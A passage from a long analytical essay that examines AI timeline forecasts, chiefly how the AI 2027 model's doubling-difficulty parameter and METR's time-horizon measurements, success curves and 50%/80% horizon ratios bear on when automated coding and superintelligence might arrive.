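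The scenario also makes a wider comparison, that the jump from one week to one year is half as hard as the jump from one hour to one week. titotal counted roughly six doublings in each jump, calculated that 0.9⁶ is about 0.5, and concluded that the numbers agreed. But in working hours each jump is slightly less than six doublings, so at d = 0.9 the later jump is about 60% as hard as the earlier one. It would be half as hard if d were about 0.87. The difference is small for such a rough judgement, but the scenario's wording implies that difficulty falls slightly faster than it does in the model.

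In the model that the project released in December 2025, d is uncertain, with a median of 0.92 in Lifland's version. Going from 15 minutes to ten years requires 13% more additional skill at that value than at 0.9. Lifland nevertheless became more confident in superexponential growth, and now thinks *AI 2027* should have given it a probability of more than 45%. The new model's dates are later mainly because AI systems help less in it before they can fully automate coding.

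The choice of 0.92 is mostly a judgement. It is close to the 0.916 that titotal got by fitting the same formula to METR's early data, but a curve that never becomes infinite fitted those data about equally well. The project also puts more weight on its conceptual arguments than on the recent speed-up in horizon growth. Hilton considers it unreasonable to give a superexponential fit to METR's 50% horizons more than about a 5% probability. His figure is about the curve that best describes measured horizons, while the project's 45% is about how future horizons will respond to effective compute. Someone could accept both figures by expecting doublings to start getting easier at task lengths METR hasn't measured.

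### How much the dates depend on d

In the December 2025 model, raising d from 0.92 to 1 delays superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. This comparison keeps everything else fixed, including the current doubling time, the horizon an Automated Coder needs, the forecasts of computing power and staff, and the rates at which AIs speed up research and learn to choose good experiments.

The only role of d in the model is to help set how much effective compute developers need to build an Automated Coder. Going from one hour to 125 years takes about 18 doublings, which require 9.7τ at d = 0.92 and 17.9τ at d = 1. The requirement rises by 85%, but the wait for superintelligence more than doubles. One reason is that growth in computing power and staff slows over time in the model, so the additional effective compute accumulates more slowly. The same slowdown then delays progress from an Automated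 Coder to superintelligence.

The project's developers checked this explanation after a reader noticed that d seemed to affect what happened after coding was automated. With d at 0.99, the model gave an Automated Coder in January 2040 and superintelligence in March 2044. They then restored d and instead raised the current doubling time to 9.5 months, which gave December 2039 and February 2044. The formula predicts nearly the same equivalence. With d = 0.99, 18 doublings take 1.7 times as long as with d = 0.92, and 1.7 times Lifland's median doubling time of 5.5 months is about 9.4 months. An error in d can thus have the same effect on the forecast as an error in the current doubling time, although METR's data measure only the latter at all directly.

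Kokotajlo's dates are less sensitive than Lifland's because he requires a shorter horizon, which leaves fewer doublings for d to affect. With his other settings unchanged, exponential growth delays the Automated Coder by five years, from 2029 to 2034. If the doubling time is also set to about four months, as recent models had suggested, the date becomes 2030 and most of the delay disappears.

In *AI 2027*'s simpler model, with every parameter at its median, the superhuman coder arrives in January 2027 if growth is superexponential and in September 2028 if it is exponential. The difference is only 20 months, partly because in that model AI systems speed up research so much that the additional doublings pass quickly. The importance of d therefore depends on how much AIs will help with research before they can do it themselves, because each additional doubling takes longer when they help less.

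It may be a mistake to change d without also changing the required horizon. Kokotajlo points out that someone who expects exponential growth probably means something different by a long horizon. He considers it natural to read a one-year horizon as meaning that a company is better off using the AI for programming tasks much shorter than a year and hiring a human for much longer ones. On this reading, exponential growth would never produce an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length. Someone who rejects this reading might also reject the idea that an Automated Coder needs a horizon of 125 years.

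Suppose the horizon is now one hour and doubles every 5.5 months at first, and AIs don't help with research. Reaching a horizon of 125 years takes 4.4 years at d = 0.92 and 8.2 years at d = 1. But if the forecaster who chooses d = 1 also decides that a horizon of three years is enough, the wait falls to 5.8 years, which removes almost two thirds of the difference between the forecasts.

A commenter on the December model made a related objection that the arguments for a low d concern how horizons respond to an AI's general capability, and don't imply that the capability itself will arrive sooner. Suppose a forecaster thinks replacing programmers takes a capability level of 4, and expects a ten-year horizon at that level. The forecaster then learns that doublings get easier, so the AI will reach a ten-year horizon at level 2. The forecaster should move the date earlier if a ten-year horizon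 is what makes an AI able to replace programmers. But if they chose ten years only because it seemed to correspond to level 4, they should keep the date and raise the required horizon.

The project replied that a very long horizon is direct evidence that an AI can do the job. That is a good answer if the forecaster chose the requirement by thinking about what ten-year tasks involve, because an AI that can do them most of the time probably can replace programmers, whatever its score on another scale. But the longest requirements are so far from anyone's experience that it is hard to know what an AI with a 125-year horizon could do that one with a three-year horizon couldn't. The part of the sensitivity to d that comes from those last doublings is therefore less reliable.

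### The objection about the starting horizon

The limit τ/(1 − d) doesn't depend on the current horizon. titotal objected that *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve would therefore become infinite on the same date whether AIs could currently do 15-minute tasks or nanosecond tasks. A Reddit user had lowered the simulation's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, with a median of 2035.

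Lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a factor of 60 billion, adds 35.8 doublings. If growth were exponential, at 4.5 months per doubling, they would delay the ten-year horizon by more than 13 years. In the superexponential case, where each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before (d = 0.9), the delay is only eight months. The additional doublings all come at the end of the series, where each takes very little time.

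*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts the algebra but disputes how the test treats a lower starting horizon. It argues that its reasons for expecting easier doublings refer to particular task lengths, so the difficulty of a doubling should depend on the horizon an AI has reached. If the starting horizon is lowered, the doubling from 15 to 30 minutes should still take 4.5 months, but the doublings before it should be slower, which moves the whole curve to a later date. At d = 0.9, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years, and the horizon would become infinite after about 163 years.

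The same reasoning works in the other direction. If AIs already had a horizon of 100 years and doublings had been getting easier, the observed doubling time would be short. A forecaster who then imagined a horizon of 15 minutes but kept that doubling time would be inconsistent, because the short doubling time depends on the long horizon.

This answers the nanosecond example, but it helps less when forecasters are unsure of the current horizon, as they usually are. Suppose METR measured a horizon of 15 minutes when the true horizon was 3.75, but got the doubling time right. At d = 0.9, this fourfold error in the most basic measurement barely changes the forecast. The measured doubling time gives no reason to shift the curve, so the infinite horizon arrives on the same date as before. The ten-year horizon arrives only six weeks later, compared with nine months later at d = 1.

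That insensitivity would be reasonable if doublings got easier at the same rate at every length, but the arguments for easier doublings are about long tasks in particular. Suppose doublings start getting easier at one week. If the current horizon is a quarter as long as forecasters thought, AI is two doublings further from that point than they thought. A constant d can't represent this because the formula doesn't include a length at which doublings start getting easier.

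### Lifland's estimates at different lengths

Lifland tested whether a constant d matched his intuitions. He estimated how hard it is to extend the horizon at several lengths, without knowing which values of d his answers would imply. His estimates implied a d of about 0.93 between the step from one to four hours and the step from one to four weeks, and about 0.7 between the step from one to four weeks and the step from one to four years.

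Each of these steps contains two doublings, so the formula can convert the answers into the relative amounts of additional skill required. The table shows the results, assuming a 40-hour week and a 2,000-hour year.

| Step | Implied by Lifland's estimates | Constant d = 0.92 | Constant d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 to 4 weeks | 68% | 64% | 57% |
| 1 to 4 years | 9% | 40% | 31% |

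Lifland concludes that the formula makes doublings get easier too quickly at short task lengths compared with long ones. With a constant d, doublings get easier at the same rate from the first one onwards, but he expects most of the easing to happen once tasks take weeks or months. A constant of 0.7 would match his estimate for long tasks, but he rejects it because it fits past horizons badly and looks too aggressive compared with other trends. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, he says he and his colleagues tried other functions but found none that matched his intuitions better and was about as simple.

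These estimates are weak evidence because they come from one person's experience of programming, and he had already worked out an argument for why long tasks should be easier to extend. Estimating blind kept him from aiming at a particular d, but it couldn't make his intuitions independent of that argument. The step from one to four years is also far from anything he could have seen an AI do. He agrees that the estimates aren't strong evidence, but thinks they count for a fair amount because there is so little other evidence.

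### Letting d change with length

Suppose d is 0.93 up to a horizon of one week and 0.7 afterwards, as Lifland's answers suggest. The table compares the total additional skill needed to get from a one-hour horizon to various longer ones, where τ is the additional skill needed to go from one hour to two.

| Horizon | d = 1 | Constant d = 0.92 | d = 0.93, then 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 5.3τ | 4.5τ | 4.6τ |
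| 1 month | 7.4τ | 5.7τ | 5.8τ |
| 1 year | 11.0τ | 7.5τ | 6.5τ |
| 10 years | 14.3τ | 8.7τ | 6.7τ |
| Infinite | never reached | 12.5τ | 6.8τ |

For horizons up to one month, the versions with constant and changing d are almost identical and could not be distinguished by any realistic set of measurements. They then separate quickly, and going from one month to ten years takes 3.0τ with constant d but only 1.0τ with changing d. Easing that starts later can therefore bring long horizons sooner if it is strong enough.

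Lifland's objection that 0.7 fits the past badly doesn't apply to this version, which uses 0.7 only at lengths that AIs hadn't reached, but his other objection still does. An AI with a one-month horizon would be about one sixth of the way to an infinite horizon after another 0.18τ, less than a fifth of what the doubling from one hour to two required. It is hard to believe in a change that sudden on the basis of a few intuitions about difficulty.

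Going from a one-month horizon to an infinite one would take 1.1τ, hardly more than that one early doubling. In a gentler version, doublings get easier only up to a point. Suppose that d is 0.9 until a doubling takes half as much as the first one did, and 1 after that. If the horizon starts at 15 minutes, doublings stop getting easier when it reaches about 24 hours. Reaching a ten-year horizon then takes 9.9τ, compared with 8.2τ if doublings keep getting easier and 16.3τ if they never do. Most of the reduction remains, although the horizon never becomes infinite. A forecaster can therefore expect automated coding much sooner than the exponential trend implies without accepting the infinite-horizon argument.

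The factor could also rise before it falls. If titotal is right that year-long jobs need experience that week-long ones don't, the doublings between a week and a year could take the longest. Suppose that each doubling takes τ up to one week, 1.5τ from one week to one year, and 0.5τ beyond that. Going from one hour to ten years then takes 15.4τ, compared with 14.3τ under steady exponential growth. Doublings get easier after one year in this example, but the time saved doesn't make up for the slow stretch until the horizon is several decades long.

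Kokotajlo has suggested that doublings might become easier suddenly, at a date nobody knows. The probability that this shift has already happened would then rise gradually, and a constant d slightly below 1 could roughly summarize many possible futures, each with a sharp bend in the curve at a different point. On this interpretation, several more doublings at the old pace would be weaker evidence against his view than against the view that every doubling really requires 8% less additional skill than the last.

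## What success rates show about difficulty and task length

Forecasters have mostly chosen d by judgement. Test results are a more direct check, but only at task lengths that AIs have already attempted. If each doubling of task length adds less difficulty than the last, an AI's success rate should fall more and more gently as tasks get longer. In METR's results, it mostly seems to fall at a steady rate per doubling, so difficulty appears to rise in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of human time. But the results are noisy enough that a moderate curve could go unnoticed, and METR's longest tasks are 30 hours.

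### A test based on success curves

Suppose each AI has a single ability score, θ, and all tasks of the same length are equally difficult. Let x be task length counted in doublings, and D(x) the difficulty at that length. The success rate p then follows from

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a(θ − D(x))

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The constant a, which is the same for every AI, sets how much a given difference between ability and difficulty affects those odds. METR's basic formula uses D(x) = x but gives each AI its own slope.

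Making a task one doubling longer lowers the log-odds of success by a(D(x + 1) − D(x)). If D is a straight line, every doubling lowers them by the same amount. If later doublings add less difficulty, the log-odds fall by less each time and the success curve flattens for long tasks.

The flattening should also widen the gap between an AI's 50% and 80% horizons. An AI succeeds half the time at the length where D(x) = θ, and 80% of the time where D(x) = θ − (ln 4)/a, since a success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The two horizons therefore always differ in difficulty by (ln 4)/a. If later doublings add less difficulty, that difference spans more doublings as the horizons grow.

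Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons of about one hour at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, the model predicts the following 80% horizons for stronger AIs.

| 50% horizon | 80% horizon if every doubling adds the same difficulty | 80% horizon if each doubling adds 8% less |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 4 hours | 1 hour | 48 minutes |
| 12 hours | 3 hours | 1 hour 57 minutes |
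| 1 week (40 hours) | 10 hours | 5 hours |
| 1 month (167 hours) | 42 hours | 15 hours |

At a 12-hour horizon, the ratio between the two horizons would be 4 in one case and about 6 in the other. The difference is too small to see reliably in a single AI's results, but it might show up as a trend across many AIs.

Holding the parameter *a* constant selects one difficulty scale from the many that could fit the same results. A bend in *D* would show that later doublings take less latent ability on that scale, but they might still take as much effective compute. Lifland expects doublings to start getting easier only at tasks of a week or more. The test can't detect that, because the curve would look straight for shorter tasks.

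### How straight the line is

In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR examined how much its time horizons depend on the choice of curve. It used about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, in about 80 families of similar tasks. It compared its usual curve with eleven alternatives, including some with no fixed shape. To see which predicted best, METR fitted each curve to one AI's results on all but one family, then checked the curve's predictions for the omitted family. It repeated this for every AI and family.

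A logistic curve with a single slope shared by all AIs gave the best predictions, as one would expect if D is straight, meaning each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. If later doublings added less difficulty, strong AIs would have shallower slopes than weak ones, because strong AIs go from mostly passing to mostly failing at longer task lengths. Letting each AI have its own slope should then have improved the predictions, but it made them slightly worse.

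This is weak evidence, because a slightly wrong model can predict better if it has fewer numbers to estimate. METR interprets the result to mean that the noise added by estimating a separate slope for each AI outweighs the benefit. The slopes could therefore vary moderately between AIs without the comparison detecting it. Several other curves predicted nearly as well.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the shape of D more directly. One of their models uses the equation above with the same slope for every AI, but replaces the straight line with a flexible curve. They split the task families into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. The flexible curve was more accurate than METR's shared-slope version on all twelve of their measures.

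The flexible curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Most of its improvement over the straight line came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the two gave almost the same success rates. So there is no clear sign that the curve flattens for the longest tasks, where the claim that doublings get easier would lead us to look first. But few of METR's tasks are long enough to determine the curve's shape there.

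Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's horizons with the ability scores from a more elaborate version of their model. After rescaling, the scores matched the logarithms of the horizons almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation the fit accounts for) of 0.996. METR's horizons therefore seem to measure latent ability well on these tasks, even where human time is a poor guide to difficulty.

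Another approach is to estimate difficulty without using the time people take to complete a task, then compare the two. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated the difficulty of METR's original 170 tasks based on which AIs passed or failed each one, along with results from other benchmarks. The estimates lay close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of human time, with an R² of 0.81. One unit of difficulty corresponded to a 2.26-fold increase in human time, so each doubling of time added about 0.85 units.

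An R² of 0.81 does not establish that the relationship is a straight line, because a curve can produce an R² just as high. Suppose that each of sixteen doublings, enough to go from one second to about 18 hours, adds 8% less difficulty than the one before. The last doubling then adds only 29% as much difficulty as the first, but a straight line through the points still has an R² of 0.97. The wide range of lengths makes almost any rising curve look fairly straight. Testing for a bend requires comparing the straight line with a curved one, as Nguyen and Fithian did.

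Liu and colleagues also used their line to predict how long people would take on tasks from other benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, 92% of their predictions were between half and twice the time the first human team took to solve the task. They included only challenges that at least one AI had solved, because they couldn't reliably estimate the difficulty of the others. This leaves out the hardest tasks, which would be among the most informative about the long end of the curve.

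Success curves that fit the same results about equally well can predict very different success rates on tasks much longer than an AI's horizon. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of AIs on mathematical programming puzzles, compares METR's curve with exponential decay, in which every extra minute of human time carries the same risk of failure. The two curves ranked the AIs in much the same order and gave similar horizons. But for an AI with a one-hour horizon and the slope of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's curve predicts 11% success on eight-hour tasks, while exponential decay predicts 0.4%.

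### How much tasks of equal length differ

Tasks of the same length vary a great deal in difficulty, but the test assumed they were all equally difficult. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), the statistical blogger Jonas Moss measured this variation with a two-parameter item response model. This is the exam model described earlier, with AIs as the students and tasks as the questions. Each task has its own difficulty and slope.

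Moss modeled a task's difficulty as a linear function of the logarithm of the time humans take to do it, plus a random amount specific to the task. He found little systematic curvature, but individual tasks were scattered widely around the line. In a reply to a comment, he noted that a sizeable proportion were as hard for AIs as typical tasks 22 times as long, or about 4.5 doublings longer.

Scatter on this scale flattens success curves whether or not D bends. Suppose half of the tasks at every length are as easy as tasks a quarter as long, and the other half are as hard as tasks four times as long. Take an AI whose 80% horizon would be a quarter of its 50% horizon if all tasks of equal length were equally hard. Its 50% horizon stays the same because the easy and hard tasks balance out. Its 80% horizon falls from a quarter to a seventh of the 50% horizon because the AI fails many of the hard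 tasks even at short lengths.

If the scatter is the same at every length, this affects all AIs equally. But if the scatter is greater for long tasks, the gap between the two horizons widens as horizons grow, just as it would if later doublings added less difficulty. A forecaster who saw only the success rates could mistake one cause for the other. Nguyen and Fithian's more elaborate model avoids part of this problem by letting the scatter change with length.

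The scatter also led to a dispute about 80% horizons. Moss distinguished a "typical" horizon, for tasks of average difficulty for their length, from a "marginal" one, for tasks picked at random. The two are equal at 50% success but differ widely at 80%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he calculated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of less than a minute. METR had reported about 15 minutes, so he concluded that it was reporting typical horizons and overstating the length of tasks AIs could complete 80% of the time by roughly a factor of ten.

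A METR researcher replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal version, because its curve includes every attempt at every task of a given length, whether the task is easy or hard. METR never calculates an average difficulty for tasks of equal length, so its figures couldn't have been typical horizons. Moss accepted that he was wrong, but doubted that the figures were marginal horizons either.

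The researcher also compared 80% horizons for the most recent AI in Moss's data, probably Claude Opus 4.5. Moss estimated a typical horizon of about 110 minutes and a marginal one of about 5 minutes, while METR estimated 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR joined the discussion and agreed that the marginal version was the right one to use. But his own model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AIs, whereas Moss's marginal estimate was several times shorter than METR's.

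He suspected that the difference came from tasks whose length METR had only estimated. Moss treated every recorded length as exact, so if METR had estimated two hours for a task that really takes six, it would appear in Moss's model as an unusually hard two-hour task. Such errors would exaggerate the scatter and shorten the marginal horizon. Moss thought this plausible. Even so, people who had studied the same results disagreed by more than a factor of ten about one AI's marginal 80% horizon, so a test that relies on 80% horizons warrants caution.

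Errors in task length are unlikely to explain all of the scatter, because an AI tends to get consistent results on any one task. In METR's data, when an AI attempted the same task repeatedly, it passed every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that this would happen in only about 60% of cases if success depended on task length alone. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a coding benchmark, where the same AI solved one task in nine attempts out of ten and another, from the same software project, in only one out of ten.

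Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, studied one AI's attempts at 45,769 coding tasks. They tried to predict which tasks it would solve at least once, using features such as the size of the code base and how scattered the edits in the correct solution were. Given one task the AI solved and one it didn't, their model ranked the solved one as easier 86% of the time. Scattered edits and large code bases made tasks harder, while the wording of the instructions mattered little on average.

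Their model needs the correct solution as input, but others do not. In a test that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues describe, the model from *Agent psychometrics* (2026) scored 79% on the same kind of comparison using only the problem statement, and 84% with more information about the task. By contrast, models given the beginning of an attempt could hardly predict whether it would do better or worse than the same AI's other attempts at that task. So most of what is predictable about success depends on which task the AI attempts.

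If scattered edits make tasks hard, researchers could extend the curve to longer tasks by measuring how the number of scattered edits grows with project length. They could then estimate how difficulty grows before any AI can do the longest projects. Al-Haque and Johnson didn't record human times, so their results can't yet show how scattered edits increase with task length. All their attempts also came from a single AI, and other AIs may struggle with different things.

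### The gap between 50% and 80% horizons

METR's figures seem at first to show the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons widening, as it would if successive doublings added less difficulty. The 50% horizon was about 4 times the 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 7 times for Claude Opus 4.5, and about 10 times for Claude Opus 4.6. If every doubling added the same difficulty, the ratio should have stayed at about 4. The ratio for Opus 4.6 also exceeds the 6 that the model predicts at 12 hours if each doubling adds 8% less difficulty than the one before.

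But METR calculated these figures from different versions of its task suite and curve, and the 42 minutes for Opus 4.5 depends on the researcher's guess about which AI it was. METR also reads each AI's 80% horizon off a curve with only two fitted numbers, so the top and bottom of the curve can't move independently. If an AI improves on tasks that it passes 20% of the time, the whole curve can flatten, which can lower its 80% horizon even though the AI has become more capable.

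Failures on trivial tasks have a similar effect. The logistic curve predicts that a strong AI will almost never fail a task that takes a person a few seconds, but AIs occasionally do. METR's fitting method heavily penalises a curve for giving a low probability to something that happened. A failure that the curve gave a one in a thousand chance counts ten times as much as a failure it gave even odds. The method therefore produces a flatter curve, which gives such failures a higher probability but also lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon.

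METR showed how much results on short tasks affect horizon estimates by recalculating Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The ratio between the two horizons fell from about 10 to less than 4.5, although the results on long tasks hadn't changed.

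Errors in recorded task lengths also make an AI's success curve look flatter than it is. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. If some tasks recorded as four hours really take one, and others really take sixteen, an AI will pass more of the supposedly long tasks and fail more of the supposedly short ones than it otherwise would.

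These errors probably distort the results most for the longest tasks. Most of those tasks have estimated lengths, which are less accurate than timings. Tasks whose lengths were overestimated are also more likely to end up among the longest recorded. If a task recorded as 24 hours really takes 12, the step from 12-hour to 24-hour tasks will seem to add no difficulty. Difficulty could therefore rise in a straight line with true length and still appear to level off with recorded length.

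METR tried to correct for the errors by adding more, seeing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to a record with no errors. The table compares Opus 4.6's horizons with and without this correction.

| How METR analysed Opus 4.6's results | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual curve | 12 hours | about 1 hour 10 minutes | 10 |
| Usual curve, corrected for errors in task length | 7 hours 38 minutes | 1 hour 16 minutes | 6.0 |
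| Same correction, using only unpublished tasks | 5 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 1 minute | 5.2 |
| Same correction, with a curve that allows for occasional failures on easy tasks | 7 hours 4 minutes | 1 hour 25 minutes | 5.0 |
| Usual curve, counting every task under 15 minutes as passed | 9 hours | over 2 hours | under 4.5 |

The results are compatible with a ratio close to 4, which would mean that doublings add equal difficulty, and with a ratio of 6 or more, which would suggest that they get easier. METR warns that the correction is very uncertain. The corrections would also change the ratios for earlier AIs, probably making them smaller, because errors in task length had lowered 80% horizons for AIs of every generation. A fair test would analyse all the AIs in the same way and check whether the ratio still grew. The curve with a shared slope can't be used for this test, because it always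 gives every AI the same ratio.

### Different kinds of work

A success curve can also flatten because the long tasks in a suite differ in kind from the short ones. The effect could be large, because horizons differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, although the same AI could do software tasks that take people far longer. If a suite's short tasks were mostly physical chores and its long ones mostly programming, AIs might do better on the long tasks.

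METR's suite is less mixed than that, but a few tasks can still have a large effect. When METR left out the tasks it had published, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 12 hours to just over seven. Most of the difference came from a handful of AI research optimisation tasks, which Opus 4.6 seems especially good at. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the published tasks. If suites include more optimisation tasks like these at longer lengths, success will fall more slowly with length, and later doublings will seem easier than they are for software work in general.

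The slope also depends on the kind of work. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to rate more than 60,000 AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. The tasks took people from less than a minute to more than a week, with a median of 2.75 hours. An answer counted as a success if a manager would have accepted it without edits.

Task length made little difference to success rates in their data. Making a task ten times as long would lower a success rate of 60% to about 53%. With the slope they estimate for METR's data, the same increase would lower it to about 34%. The effect of length also varied by occupation. Longer tasks were clearly harder in engineering and management, but about half of the job families showed no reliable relationship between length and success.

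Mertens and colleagues considered whether their workers had misjudged how long the tasks take. Misjudgment could explain the whole difference from METR's slope only if the typical reported time were wrong by a factor of about 5.5, which they thought implausible. They also found steep slopes in METR's data after leaving out the shortest tasks. They think a better explanation is that METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers, while theirs are more open-ended and draw on a wider mix of knowledge.

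Their results also bear on the test's assumption that a is the same for every AI. Leading AIs from 2025 had almost exactly the same slope as earlier ones, so newer AIs had improved by about as much on long tasks as on short ones, which supports the assumption. But large AIs had a steeper slope than small ones, and their lead was bigger on short tasks than on long ones. Increasing an AI's size may therefore help less with long tasks than other improvements do.

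With a slope this shallow, a time horizon can grow quickly while AIs improve only slightly. Mertens and colleagues found that the length of task AIs could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than in most of METR's estimates. Over the same period, success rates rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. For this reason, they prefer to measure progress by success rates. In work like this, doubling task length might take very little additional ability, whether from one hour to two or from one month to two.

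On some tasks, the usual proxies for length don't predict success. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, was unrelated to how often an AI could do it. METR doesn't know why. Price may be a poor measure of hours, or hours may be a poor measure of difficulty for AIs. Only the second explanation would count against using task length to measure difficulty, and we can't tell which is right from prices alone.

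### Tasks longer than 30 hours

The success rates in these studies don't show how difficulty rises for connected tasks that take between a week and a month. METR's analysis and the reanalyses of its data stop at 30 hours, less than one working week. Workers estimated that a few of the tasks Mertens and colleagues used took a week or more. But the AIs received everything they needed in the instructions and wrote a single answer of up to 700 words, so they never had to keep track of earlier work or repair it. Nguyen and Fithian note that the straight line may not continue at greater lengths and could become unusually flat or steep.

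Longer tasks would make the competing views easier to tell apart. The table shows how often an AI with a one-week horizon should succeed at longer tasks under two assumptions. The first is that its odds of success halve when task length doubles from one hour to two, as they did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The second is that the values forecasters use for d apply to difficulty as well as to effective compute.

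| How difficulty changes | Success at month-long tasks | Success at year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling adds the same | 19% | 2% |
| Each doubling adds 8% less | 29% | 11% |
| Each adds 7% less up to one week, then 30% less | 31% | 20% |

Distinguishing a 19% success rate from a 30% one would take more than a hundred independent month-long tasks, by a standard calculation that allows a one-in-five chance of missing a real difference. Far fewer year-long tasks would be enough, because the predicted success rates are much further apart at that length, but each task would be extremely expensive to create and time. METR's November 2026 update adds tasks longer than those in these analyses, though timing each one even once would take a professional weeks of work.

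If METR relies on estimates for such tasks instead, errors in length could easily be larger than the effect it is looking for. If difficulty rises in a straight line, an AI with a one-week horizon should pass 19% of month-long tasks. But if the tasks estimated at a month really took people only a week, the AI would pass half of them, and month-long tasks would appear much easier than the straight line predicts.

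## What the growth of horizons over time can show

Tests can't yet measure how difficulty rises between week-long and month-long tasks, so forecasters also look at how fast horizons have grown from one AI to the next. If each doubling takes less additional skill than the last, and AI companies add skill at a steady pace, doublings should come faster and faster. They have come faster since about 2024, but several other causes could explain this, and part of the speed-up depends on which tasks METR uses.

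### How fast horizons have doubled

In January 2026 METR published doubling times for three overlapping periods, calculated with its old task suite and with the larger one that replaced it.

| AIs released since | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR didn't rerun the oldest AIs on the new suite, so it reused their old horizons in the first row. In the second row, switching suites cut the doubling time by a fifth. The original GPT-4's estimated horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, so the gap between them grew from 4.7 doublings to 5.9 even though neither AI had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. If a suite's long tasks happen to be easy for their length, recent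 progress will look faster than it was.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file as of October 2026, gives horizons of 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. These values reflect METR's March 2026 correction of a statistical setting that had made its success curves too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent AIs by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling, and changed earlier ones less. The 89-day figure is therefore probably a little too short.

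The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, a range of 3.5 doublings. It is this wide, Cotra explains in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, because METR's suite had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. The remaining five are too few to show where its limit lies. METR considers its measurements reliable only up to 16 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview's horizon is longer than that.

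METR's November update, which used much longer tasks, found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America. If the best AIs now have horizons of about one working week, according to another second-hand account, horizons grew by 1.7 doublings in the seven to nine months after Opus 4.6. That is one doubling every four to five months, slower than METR's doubling time of 89 days. This is weak evidence because the comparison mixes two task suites, but it gives no sign that doublings have kept getting faster.

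### Why faster growth need not mean easier doublings

The time a doubling takes is the additional skill it requires divided by the rate at which AI companies add skill. A fall in doubling time from 196 days to 89 could mean that a doubling now takes 45% as much additional skill as it used to, that companies add skill 2.2 times as fast, or a mixture of the two.

Companies have changed how they train AIs, and METR suggested in its first paper that training them specifically to act as agents might explain the faster growth of 2024 and 2025. It added that this could be a one-time boost, in which case growth would slow again. titotal quotes this passage and suggests that the new training may instead have moved AI onto a faster exponential. A one-time change would bend the trend once, while easier doublings would make it curve upward continually. These patterns are hard to tell apart with so few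 AIs on either side of the bend.

Release dates can also create a false speed-up. METR plots each AI at its public release, which may be months after the company finished training it. OpenAI reportedly held GPT-4 for seven months, while xAI released Grok 3 after about one. When these delays shrink, progress looks faster than it was. For example, o3 came out 25 months after GPT-4 with a horizon 5.1 doublings longer, or one doubling every 4.9 months. If OpenAI held GPT-4 for seven months and o3 for only one, that progress took 31 months, or 6.1 months per doubling. *AI 2027* had treated shrinking delays as a reason to expect superexponential growth, but titotal showed that they count against it, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

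Since late 2025, help from AI systems has probably mattered more than either of these. METR attributed about 80% of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

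Whether this speed-up exists at all depends on which models one counts. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The speed-up becomes clear only when METR includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. METR's horizon chart shows public models, so an acceleration of this kind could appear on it late or not at all.

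### Four curves that fit equally well

For AIs released up to March 2025, METR compared an exponential trend with a straight line and with a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date. The exponential fitted much better. This counts against the idea that horizons were already on a hyperbolic path, but most of the fast growth came after March 2025.

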